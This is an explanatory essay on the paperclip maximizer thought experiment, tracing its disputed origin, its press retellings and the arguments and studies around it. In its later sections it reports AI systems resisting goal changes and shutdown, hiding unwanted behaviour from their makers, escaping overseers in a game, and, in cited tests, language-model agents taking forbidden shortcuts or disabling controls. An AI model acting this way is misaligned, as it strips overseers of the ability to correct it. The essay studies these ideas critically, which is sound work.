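Yudkowsky's message came almost five months before the conference, but Bostrom must have written his paper some time before he presented it. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom cited Yudkowsky in the paper on friendliness as a goal and on an experiment about whether a confined AI could talk its keepers into releasing it. He credited nobody for the paperclip example. He may have invented it, or heard it in conversation and thought it too slight to credit.

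Yudkowsky has cautiously claimed the idea, saying "As far as I know, it's me" on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018. Five years later he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message he remembered sending to either Extropians or SL4, a mailing list he had founded, but nobody is known to have collected the money. He recalled describing a scenario in which people lost control of an AI's utility function, the score by which it ranks possible outcomes, and the most efficient way to raise that score turned out to be making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

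Somebody later searched both archives with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. But they wrongly dated the first discussion of them on SL4 to June 2004. Yudkowsky (2004) was already arguing about paperclip machines there on 15 February, in a message headed *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. Since the search missed this message, it could have missed an older one too.

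Reference works have also changed their accounts of the idea's origin. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a site for Yudkowsky's readers, credited Bostrom with describing the machine first. After the AI Alignment Forum took over the entry, editors traced the idea to conversations between the two men in about 2003, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. His message is the earliest public text anyone has found, but that doesn't show who had the idea.

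### A wrong goal, or a goal that nobody chose

AI researchers distinguish two ways a system can end up with a bad goal. In outer misalignment, the goal that people specify is wrong or incomplete. In inner misalignment, training leaves the system with a different goal from the one people specified, even if the specified goal was good. These terms came into use around 2019, after both men had first written about paperclips.

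Readers usually take Bostrom's story as a case of outer misalignment, in which the programmers choose a bad goal and the machine pursues it. His wording also covers a team that picked a good goal but built it into the machine incorrectly, since that too would be a big mistake in designing its goal system. The distinction matters less for the machine he imagined, whose makers write its goal down explicitly, than for one that acquires its goal through training.

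Yudkowsky has said that he meant something closer to inner misalignment. In a December 2018 tweet, he described an "utter alignment failure" that leaves a superintelligence with a goal that looks random to people. The structure that best satisfies this goal per gram of matter happens to be tiny and shaped like a paperclip. Nobody in this version wants paperclips, and the goal has nothing to do with holding paper together.

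Yudkowsky used an example about smiles in 2008 to make a related point, and it helps show how this could happen. Suppose developers train a system to make people happy. They can't inspect its goal directly, so they reward it when people seem pleased. The system might learn a goal that responds to the shape of a smile. This hardly matters as long as the system can only talk to people, because it then has to please them to get smiles.

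But if the system later gains control over large amounts of matter, people become an inefficient way to make smiles. A 70-kilogram person has one face, while 70 kilograms of plastic would make a million smiles of 0.07 grams each, or more if they were smaller. A real system might have learned to respond to some feature that people have no word for, and the most efficient way to produce that feature might be an object that looks like a bent bit of wire.

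If the developers had written "maximize smiles" into the system themselves, the result would have been the same, but the problem to fix would have been different. They could have prevented it by choosing a better goal, by having the system infer what people want, as Bostrom suggested, or by keeping the ability to revise the goal later. If the system doesn't acquire the goal they choose, they also need training methods that reliably produce the intended goal and a way to find out what goal a system has before it becomes powerful. If they have neither, they have a reason not to build it. Two people can therefore agree that the paperclip machine is dangerous but want to fund different research.

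Yudkowsky's early messages don't make clear what he originally meant. In March 2003 he didn't say where the machine's goal came from. Keith Henson later suggested that a machine might think about what paper clips are for, switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, and finally abandon paper for magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied in February 2004 that none of this would matter to a mind that only wanted paperclips, and that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process". He was imagining someone building such a machine, apparently on purpose. But the remark was an aside in an argument about whether distant parts of one mind would stay in agreement, so it is weak evidence against his later account.

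### From paperclips to squiggles

The AI Alignment Forum's editors eventually renamed the machine. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* now describes an AI that fills the universe with molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. According to a historical note there, many people had taken the old name to mean an AI instructed to manufacture paperclips. The editors first wrote that inner misalignment was the originally intended lesson, then changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that it was. The later wording is more accurate, because the only evidence of his intention is his later statements.

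Some readers objected to the change. They thought the paperclip and squiggle stories were different ideas, and that the paperclip story was useful for explaining the subject to newcomers even if nobody expected it to come true. One of them could find no argument that a superintelligence would be more likely to make squiggles than anything else.

The revision was also incomplete. The entry still concludes that a reliably safe AI would need programmers to give it human values, or the goal of inferring them and the ability to do so. This advice addresses the difficulty of choosing the right goal, but is of little use when a system has learned a goal its programmers never gave it.

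According to the entry, paperclips served as the example because hardly anyone would build such a machine and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in a war. If the machine killed everyone to win a war, listeners might argue about the war. With paperclips, they can focus on two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

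Campaigners usually choose examples that stir emotion, such as the stories of Etan Patz and Adam Walsh. Whoever chose the paperclip gave up that advantage for clarity, but the example can still mislead. Paperclips are useful and real firms sell them, so a listener easily imagines a firm that ordered the machine to make more. Nobody would have ordered useless squiggles, so "squiggle" is probably a better name for what Yudkowsky says he meant, but it is harder to picture, and newspapers still write about paperclips.

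### The factory in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom took the example to a much larger audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that appears in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), he compared an AI with "a green scaly space alien". The alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring, but an AI needn't care about any of them for their own sake. This repeats his first point of 2003, that people shouldn't assume a mind will resemble theirs.

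Later in the book, Bostrom imagined an AI that manages production in a factory. Somebody gives it the final goal of maximizing the manufacture of paperclips, and it converts the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. In this version, he replaced the programmers' mistake with a factory AI that is assigned its goal, so people who say that somebody tells the machine to make paperclips are following the book.

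Bostrom used the paperclip factory as an example of infrastructure profusion, in which a machine turns everything it can reach into equipment for some goal. He had a separate name, perverse instantiation, for cases in which a machine satisfies the words of a goal in a way that its makers would hate. Asking for only a million paperclips might not help, because the machine, like Soares's broom filling its cauldron, could never be quite certain that it had finished.

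Bostrom's policy advice had also changed, at least according to one critic, though he still used the paperclip maximizer to illustrate the danger. In 2003 he had recommended building advanced AI as soon as it could be done carefully. Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, took him to be arguing that governments should regulate it heavily and perhaps restrict its development to a small set of approved researchers.

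### Playing the machine

In October 2017 Frank Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center, released *Universal Paperclips*, a free game in which the player is the machine. It is a clicker game, in which players press a button to raise a number and then buy things that raise it automatically. *2017: Universal Paperclips*, a history of the game, traces the genre partly to *Cow Clicker* (2010), Ian Bogost's parody of Facebook games. Its players could click on a cow only once every six hours, but it became a hit. Lantz recalls seeing it and thinking about how to make it more fun.

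According to PCGamesInsider.biz, the player starts as an AI whose job is to run a paperclip business. Each click makes one paperclip. The player sets a price, buys wire and spends the income on machines that make paperclips automatically. As output grows, the AI's human overseers trust it more, and the player can turn that trust into processors and memory. Curing cancer or baldness earns more trust, as does giving the overseers a large cash gift.

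Then the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones. The controls for price and marketing vanish, because human customers no longer matter. The player takes the planet apart for wire and factories, then sends out self-copying probes to do the same to the rest of the universe. GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* calls the process "essentially a hostile takeover of the entire planet". Unlike many similar games, this one can be finished. It takes about six hours, according to Most Agreeable Pastime's *Universal Paperclips is the best browser game since Cookie Clicker* (2017). In one ending, the player dismantles the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own hardware to make a few more paperclips.

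The game demonstrates instrumental convergence without using the term. Players whose only goal is to make paperclips find that they need money, then trust, then computing power and finally the planet. They even cure cancer because doing so helps them make more paperclips. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* argues that the roles of player and computer overlap until the player learns to think like the machine. It compares this with what the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll calls the machine zone, the absorbed state of people who play slot machines for hours.

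The game's plot shows little about where a bad goal comes from. Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse* describes an AI that turns the universe into paperclips "once tasked with making paperclips", and the game begins with that task already in place. The game hints at the other problem near the end. By then the AI has escaped its makers' control, but some of its own probes drift away from the goal as they multiply, and the player has to fight them.

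The players come closer to inner misalignment than the plot does. They open the game for a few minutes of amusement, but an hour later many are worrying about the price of wire, because the game has rewarded them for making paperclips and they have started to care about making them. The comparison is loose, since players can close the browser. The browser version is free, so there are no sales figures to show how many people have had this experience.

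### The corporation as maximizer

Two science-fiction writers gave the machine another meaning in December 2017. Ted Chiang began his BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, with a variant from Elon Musk, in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology companies already pursue growth this single-mindedly. He thought that executives who feared such a machine were imagining a version of their own businesses. He argued that corporations lack insight, his word for people's ability to stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea.

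The same month, Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are a very old and slow kind of AI. They follow their own goals and outlive the people who work for them, and they all need revenue, whatever their other goals. This is close to instrumental convergence, since every goal requires money.

In September 2026 the Irish writer Mark O'Connell took up this reading in The Irish Times. In the 2010s he had spent months among Bostrom's circle for a book. He had not believed their prediction then and still did not, but he found some "poetic truth" in it. He described present-day techno-capitalism as a paper clip maximiser that pursues market dominance and treats human lives as raw material for profit.

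This changes who is at fault. In 2003 Bostrom blamed well-meaning programmers for a technical error that benefits nobody. In O'Connell's account, owners and investors profit from the process while other people are harmed, and he complained that the industry had lobbied hard against government regulation. A listener who accepts his version will want laws and public oversight, and research into how training shapes a machine's goals would seem irrelevant.

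Bostrom had foreseen something like O'Connell's complaint. The other danger on his 2003 list, separate from the paperclips, was that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve a select group. He also said in that paper that corporations aren't superintelligences because, although they can do things no individual can, they are too loosely organized to count as a single intellect and perform much worse than one person in many fields.

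The metaphor is weakest here, because a company depends on employees who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a reporter, and a government can fine it or break it up. The machine in the thought experiment is dangerous because it needs nobody's cooperation. Still, both accounts could be true. A company in a hurry to beat its rivals is more likely to employ programmers who make a big mistake, and more likely to release the system before anyone has found it.

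### The story in the press in September and October 2026

Journalists had many occasions to tell the story in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone, and several executives called for slower development. On 23 September the Associated Press published an explainer by Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan on how this might happen. ABC News ran it as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* (2026), and other outlets also carried it, including Gulf News, as *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*.

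Ortutay and Chan used the paperclip maximizer to illustrate misalignment, which they defined as AI models acting without authorization, coordinating with one another or evading oversight. That definition describes a kind of disobedience, but the AI in their version "was told to produce as many paper clips as possible" and does so. They also applied Bostrom's words about a false utopia to the paperclips. Bostrom used those words for a separate and subtler failure that people might now mistake for success, whereas hardly anyone would see a planet of paperclip factories that way.

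In O'Connell's retelling in The Irish Times, the AI works for a stationery company, which instructs it to maximise production. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing Us All* (2026) instead describes an AI designed to make paperclips. In the undated essay *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun also has somebody give the AI a single objective, and calls the story a thought experiment about poorly specified AI. He then suggests that a world committed to making paperclips might be surprisingly rich.

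An opinion article in Common Dreams is the exception. It draws on Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, who says that a machine left to devise its own objective is unlikely to choose one that suits people, while people who set the objective themselves face the problem of King Midas. The paperclip machine is an example of the first case, since it "alights on" its own goal. An older article from The Economist, which survives as Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, similarly describes an AI that "decides to amass" paperclips.

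| Version | How the machine comes by its goal | Whom a listener is likely to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Programmers make a mistake in designing its goal system | The programmers, for a technical error |
| Yudkowsky's explanation of 2018 | Its makers fail to control what goal it ends up with | The makers, for building what they couldn't steer |
| The Economist, in Innovation Toronto | It decides to amass paperclips | The machine |
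| IFLScience | Somebody designs it to make paperclips | The designers |
| Associated Press, in Gulf News | Somebody tells it to | Whoever gave the order |
| The Irish Times | A stationery company instructs it to | The company |
| Arun | Somebody gives it one objective | Whoever wrote the objective |
| Common Dreams | It alights on the goal by itself | Whoever let it choose |

The versions in which the machine finds its own goal are the closest to what Yudkowsky says he meant, but they also differ from it. "Decides" suggests a free choice, and Leigh's contrast suggests that people could avoid the paperclips by choosing the objective themselves. In inner misalignment, people do choose an objective and train the system on it, but the system ends up with a different one. None of the press versions describes this case, although it best fits how companies now build AI.

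The retellings also omit some of the reasons for alarm. In Bostrom's version, the machine has a use for all matter, including people. The machine in Common Dreams consumes all the metal on the planet, which would still be a catastrophe, but a human body contains only about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four paperclips. Bostrom's first sentence about paperclips also said that the machine would resist any attempt to change its goal. The Associated Press and O'Connell both leave this out, so a reader may well wonder why nobody switches the machine off.

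## The argument behind the paperclip maximizer, premise by premise

People who tell the paperclip story rarely spell out the argument behind it. Getting from a machine that makes paperclips to a lifeless planet takes four premises:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips.
2. Whatever its final goal, a sufficiently intelligent system has reason to acquire resources, stay in operation and stop people from changing that goal.
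3. Training could produce a system with a single open-ended goal, which it pursues at the expense of everything else.
4. Such a system would gain decisive power before anyone corrected it.

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The four premises need different kinds of evidence. Philosophers can debate which minds are possible without knowing much about computers, but whether a machine could take over before anyone stopped it depends on factories, companies and governments. Someone who rejects any one of the premises has no reason to accept the conclusion based on this argument.

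### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form. He pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, with nearly every point on the graph a possible mind. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could use that skill to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate decimals of pi or make paperclips. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

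Bostrom's thesis is that a machine could be highly intelligent and still have a goal like making paperclips. One objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that paperclips don't matter. Bostrom's answer draws on David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, a machine could hold all the true beliefs about ethics and still have no desire to act on them. The thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong, because a machine might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly without ever forming moral beliefs.

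Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man was irrational, but the man could still be very good at moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays. The orthogonality thesis concerns only this kind of intelligence, which is skill at achieving goals.

The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a different objection to the paperclip story in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He called such scenarios self-refuting because they need an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but foolish enough to misunderstand a simple request. He compared the paperclip machine to a robot in the television comedy *Get Smart* that hears "Kill the light" and shoots it. He argued that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and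 balancing one goal against another, so engineers could not build a superintelligence and forget to include these abilities.

Pinker agrees with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that intelligence doesn't determine goals. In the same article he answers people who fear that clever robots will want to rule by writing that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He says an AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans. He and Bostrom disagree about whether a very intelligent machine could do great harm in pursuit of a simple goal.

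The usual reply to Pinker is that the machine may understand the request perfectly without caring about it. A lawyer looking for a loophole in a contract has to know what the other side meant to see where the wording fails to say it. She works for her client, so the other side's purpose gives her no reason to stop. A paperclip machine could likewise predict how horrified its makers would be, and use the prediction to keep them from finding out.

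In another essay, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker called a system that pursues one goal and is oblivious to all others "artificially stupid". This is partly a dispute about words. If intelligence requires balancing many goals, the paperclip machine isn't intelligent, but it can still predict and plan, which makes it dangerous. Pinker added that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power. That claim is about how people develop technology, and the comparison with the lawyer doesn't rebut it.

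Pinker's objection works better against some versions of the story than others. In versions where somebody tells a finished superintelligence to make paperclips, the machine must already have some goal that leads it to follow instructions. If that goal is to do what people mean, Pinker is right and the disaster doesn't happen. The reply that a machine can understand what people mean without caring about it fits versions in which the machine has the bad goal before anyone gives it an order.

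### Resources, survival and other common means

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom developed the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people with very different aims file tax returns, though hardly any of them feel an urge to, because not filing causes trouble that interferes with most of those aims.

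Bostrom listed five means that would serve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. A machine that no longer exists can't make paperclips, and one whose makers change its goal to staples will make fewer of them. More computing power, better factories and more metal would all raise output.

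He attached conditions to these. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, or decide that extra intelligence isn't worth the resources it requires. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock. An agent that lacks efficient technology or faces equally strong rivals may not find expansion worthwhile. The case for unlimited expansion is strongest for a superintelligence that has no rivals and can build spacecraft that copy themselves, since a single launch could then give it much of the reachable universe.

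Bostrom's definition runs together what would help an agent and what the agent would do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these and adds a stronger claim that the argument for catastrophe needs:

- **Goal realization:** certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
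- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

Thorstad is sure that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people sometimes pursue money, few do so at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world.

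A defender of the story can answer that the paperclip machine has no such scruples, because it cares only about paperclips. That is true by stipulation, but it implies that pursuing useful means leads to catastrophe only when an agent's other values are missing or very weak. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether anyone will build such an agent.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

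In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems that seemed to strengthen this reasoning. In their model, as Thorstad explains, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, shuffle it among the states in every possible way, and count how many shuffles make each action the best one.

Suppose a machine can either switch off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. The off state has the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the other states has it in 18, so staying on is the better choice in three-quarters of the assignments. If the running machine had 99 final states to choose from, the share would be 99 percent.

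The paper defines the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward in the state itself, and V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from that state on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count toward that total, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that, under most shuffles, a state that offers more options has at least as much power as one that offers fewer. They also proved that keeping more options open tends to be the best choice. From this they conjectured that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

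Thorstad points out that power in this sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent whose goal is to save the whales would seek it too. The theorems may show that a machine would avoid being switched off, but not that it would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues gave no extended argument for their conjecture about resources.

He also imagines designers avoiding the danger by replacing the off state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, that the machine can never leave. With ten dreams and three working states, the highest reward falls on a dream in 10 of every 13 cases, so by the same counting most machines would choose to enter Dreamland. That would make the danger easy to fix. But if the result seems absurd because any sensible machine would treat ten similar dreams as one, then counting states was not a good guide to what a machine would do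 in the first place.

Thorstad's last objection is that nobody gets their values at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Randomly reordering those preferences would usually make him a criminal, but it isn't just luck that he isn't one. Similarly, a trained AI system's values aren't random.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly answered this in 2023. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result therefore depends less on random values, but a machine that avoids shutdown is still far from one that takes power from humanity.

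Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, uses ordinary decision theory to ask what an agent with random desires is likely to choose. He calls the agent Sia and assigns her a random degree of desire for each way the world might turn out. If she has two acts to choose from, she is equally likely to choose either. If she has more, she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble over many outcomes averages the good with the bad, so its expected value tends to be middling, and a middling option rarely beats several others. An act whose outcome is certain has a better chance of coming first, because that outcome may be very good or very bad.

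Gallow also found biases towards keeping one's desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later. He found no bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that his results support Bostrom weakly at best. The biases can conflict. In an online reply to critics, he explained that when an early move opens up more choices, Sia is more likely to make it because more plans begin with it, but its less predictable results make her less likely to. He did not know which effect would be stronger in a particular case.

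Gallow told his critics that the best place to object was his way of assigning probabilities to desires, but he asked what they would use instead. A defender of the paperclip story could reasonably reply that Sia's desires attach to whole worlds separately, so she may prefer a world with no paperclips to one with a trillion, whereas a paperclip maximizer ranks worlds by the amount of something, and more matter allows more of it. Most systems will have a use for resources if training tends to produce goals of that kind, but far fewer will seek resources without end if it tends to produce many goals that limit one another.

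Bostrom's claim about keeping one's goals has also met opposition. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader replied that people may well build AI systems that judge the future by their present values, roughly as humans do. Such a system would count a future change of goal as a loss, even if abstract rationality didn't oblige it to.

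### Tests of language models

The theorems concern idealized agents, but researchers can also test existing systems. The 2025 study *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The tasks are meant to reveal whether a model reasons in favour of evading shutdown, hacking computers, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned or deceiving people.

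Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the tasks to 16 successive versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This last stage rewards the model for reaching an objective, so on a simple reading of instrumental convergence, the score should rise.

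Instrumental reasoning rose and then fell during training. Another AI model, acting as judge, found it in 19 of the 76 answers (25 percent) after the first stage and in 29 after the second. The count peaked at 35 (46 percent) early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 9 (12 percent) in the finished model. Between the first-stage model and the finished one, the verdict changed on 16 tasks, 13 of them towards less instrumental reasoning. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time.

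The peak is less certain than the final drop. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 55 percent of answers at the peak and 88 percent at the end. The paper gives two different p-values for the same test of the drop, 0.015 in the summary and 0.009 in the main text, but both are below the usual threshold of 0.05. A larger version of the model showed a similar drop, from 36 to 22 percent. These results count against the idea that rewarding a model for reaching objectives always makes it reason more about power. But the tasks recorded what the model wrote, so they don't show what it would do as an agent with a long-term goal.

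*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models act when given ordinary office problems to solve on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one problem, a cloud service will slow down because its budget has run short. The model can cut back the service and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it can save a training run by the approved method or by disabling the controls that are about to shut the run down.

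Each model attempted seven problems in eight variants, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs across all models. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that the models could finish the task only by taking the forbidden shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

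This is modest evidence that some current models break rules when that helps with a task. It falls far short of Thorstad's catastrophic goal pursuit, since the agents were trying to finish assigned jobs. Some of the shortcuts were also ordinary rule-breaking, not the kinds of means Bostrom lists. The low rate is still useful because the researchers tried to avoid the faults of earlier experiments. Some of those had reported that models often sabotage their own shutdown, but follow-up work traced much of the effect to ambiguous instructions. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) called the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI limited and often anecdotal.

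### Whether training would produce a single open-ended goal

The paperclip maximizer pursues one goal without limit and never abandons it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, notes that he seems to suppose programmers could give an AI stable and overwhelming final goals, and that he relies on this possibility when he answers critics of the orthogonality thesis. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom had gone further, saying it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like paperclips than one with humanlike values. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal down, but developers now train their systems rather than writing their goals by hand.

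Around 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, criticized the classic arguments for misdescribing how people develop AI. The thought experiments suggest that somebody builds a very capable mind and then gives it a goal. In machine learning, a system's abilities and goals take shape during the same training. A brilliant mind that cares only about paperclips may be possible, but that doesn't mean this process is likely to produce one. If a house-cleaning robot throws away the owner's letters and vacuums up the hamster, it is a bad cleaner rather than a good cleaner with bad values, and its makers can't sell it until they find a better way to convey what customers want.

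The best reply is that an agent can keep its abilities when circumstances change but use them for a goal its makers did not intend. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, though it was still good at finding its way around and picking things up. The researchers could not have told from its behaviour during training that it valued the keys themselves.

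Thorstad accepts such examples but doubts that more capable systems would make the same mistakes. The agents were very simple, he argues, and a system that has learned from text on nearly every subject is much less likely to mistake keys for the point of the game. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, as Russell's imagined cancer machine does, GPT-4o refused and said its aim would be to end suffering and save lives.

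Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a related argument on the forum LessWrong in 2023. He said earlier writers had treated giving a machine an adequate account of human values as a central difficulty. He argued that this part of the problem had turned out easier than they expected, because GPT-4 could already judge ordinary situations about as sensibly as most people, and developers could consult its judgments.

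Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and had worried that it wouldn't act on them. People give Pinker the same reply, but it only partly answers Barnett. He had claimed that developers now have a usable judge of outcomes to build into training, which they lacked before, not that a model which understands human values must care about them.

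However, a system under heavy pressure to score well with such a judge may find outcomes that the judge rates too highly, and the theorem by Marklund and colleagues applies to fixed objectives of this kind too. A model's answers to moral questions are also weak evidence of how it will act. The agents that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested could read the rules in the files available to them, and a few broke them anyway. Barnett's argument therefore weakens the versions of the story in which the machine doesn't know what people want, but it is less effective against those in which training leaves the machine with some other goal.

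### Coherent and erratic failures

A system could also fail without pursuing any wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how often models fail in each way by dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 0. One model always answers 3, while another answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A paperclip maximizer would fail like the first model, in the same direction every time.

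One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, or inconsistency between attempts. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

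In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models were better at both identifying the target and moving towards it consistently, but the first ability improved faster with size. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

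Critics thought this went well beyond the evidence. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper moves from its technical measure to the everyday meaning of "incoherent". The measure is only a proportion, so it can mislead. If the correct answer is 0, a model that answers 1 or −1 at random has an average squared error of 1, but scores as more incoherent than the model that always answers 3. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. For instance, questions that call for longer reasoning tend to be harder, so difficulty could explain part of the trend. Hägele and colleagues did address this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were still less consistent.

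An erratic system can also be effective if it is capable enough. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, a system with a capability of 100 that applies a fifth of it coherently has an effective capability of 20, compared with 9 for a system with a capability of 10 that applies nine-tenths coherently.

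Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit of their results, which is that they believe their tasks rewarded the right things. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake will dominate as models improve, because capable models will get better at pursuing what training rewarded. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario, in which a machine picks up a goal by accident, than against a scenario like that of Midas, in which a machine faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal.

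### Power before correction

The argument assumes that the machine can defeat attempts to stop it, since otherwise a machine with a bad goal is only a nuisance. In Popular Science, Pinker calls an AI that tries to seize power without human help "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who argues that a superintelligent program might design a faster chip in an instant, but somebody would still have to manufacture it in a plant that needs enormous amounts of energy, special equipment and materials from all over the world. Pinker adds that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, which a computer can't do just by thinking faster.

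MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI's capabilities could rise rapidly. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can enlarge a computer far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. An AI that improves AI systems could also speed up its own improvement. Its main example is Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But a program can play millions of games of Go against itself, whereas developing a new drug or building a chip factory takes time in the physical world. The example shows that machines don't have to stop at human level, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast they could acquire power outside a game.

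Pinker also wrote in 2018 that he knew of no project to build an AI with general human abilities. MIRI notes that building one is now the stated aim of the leading AI companies.

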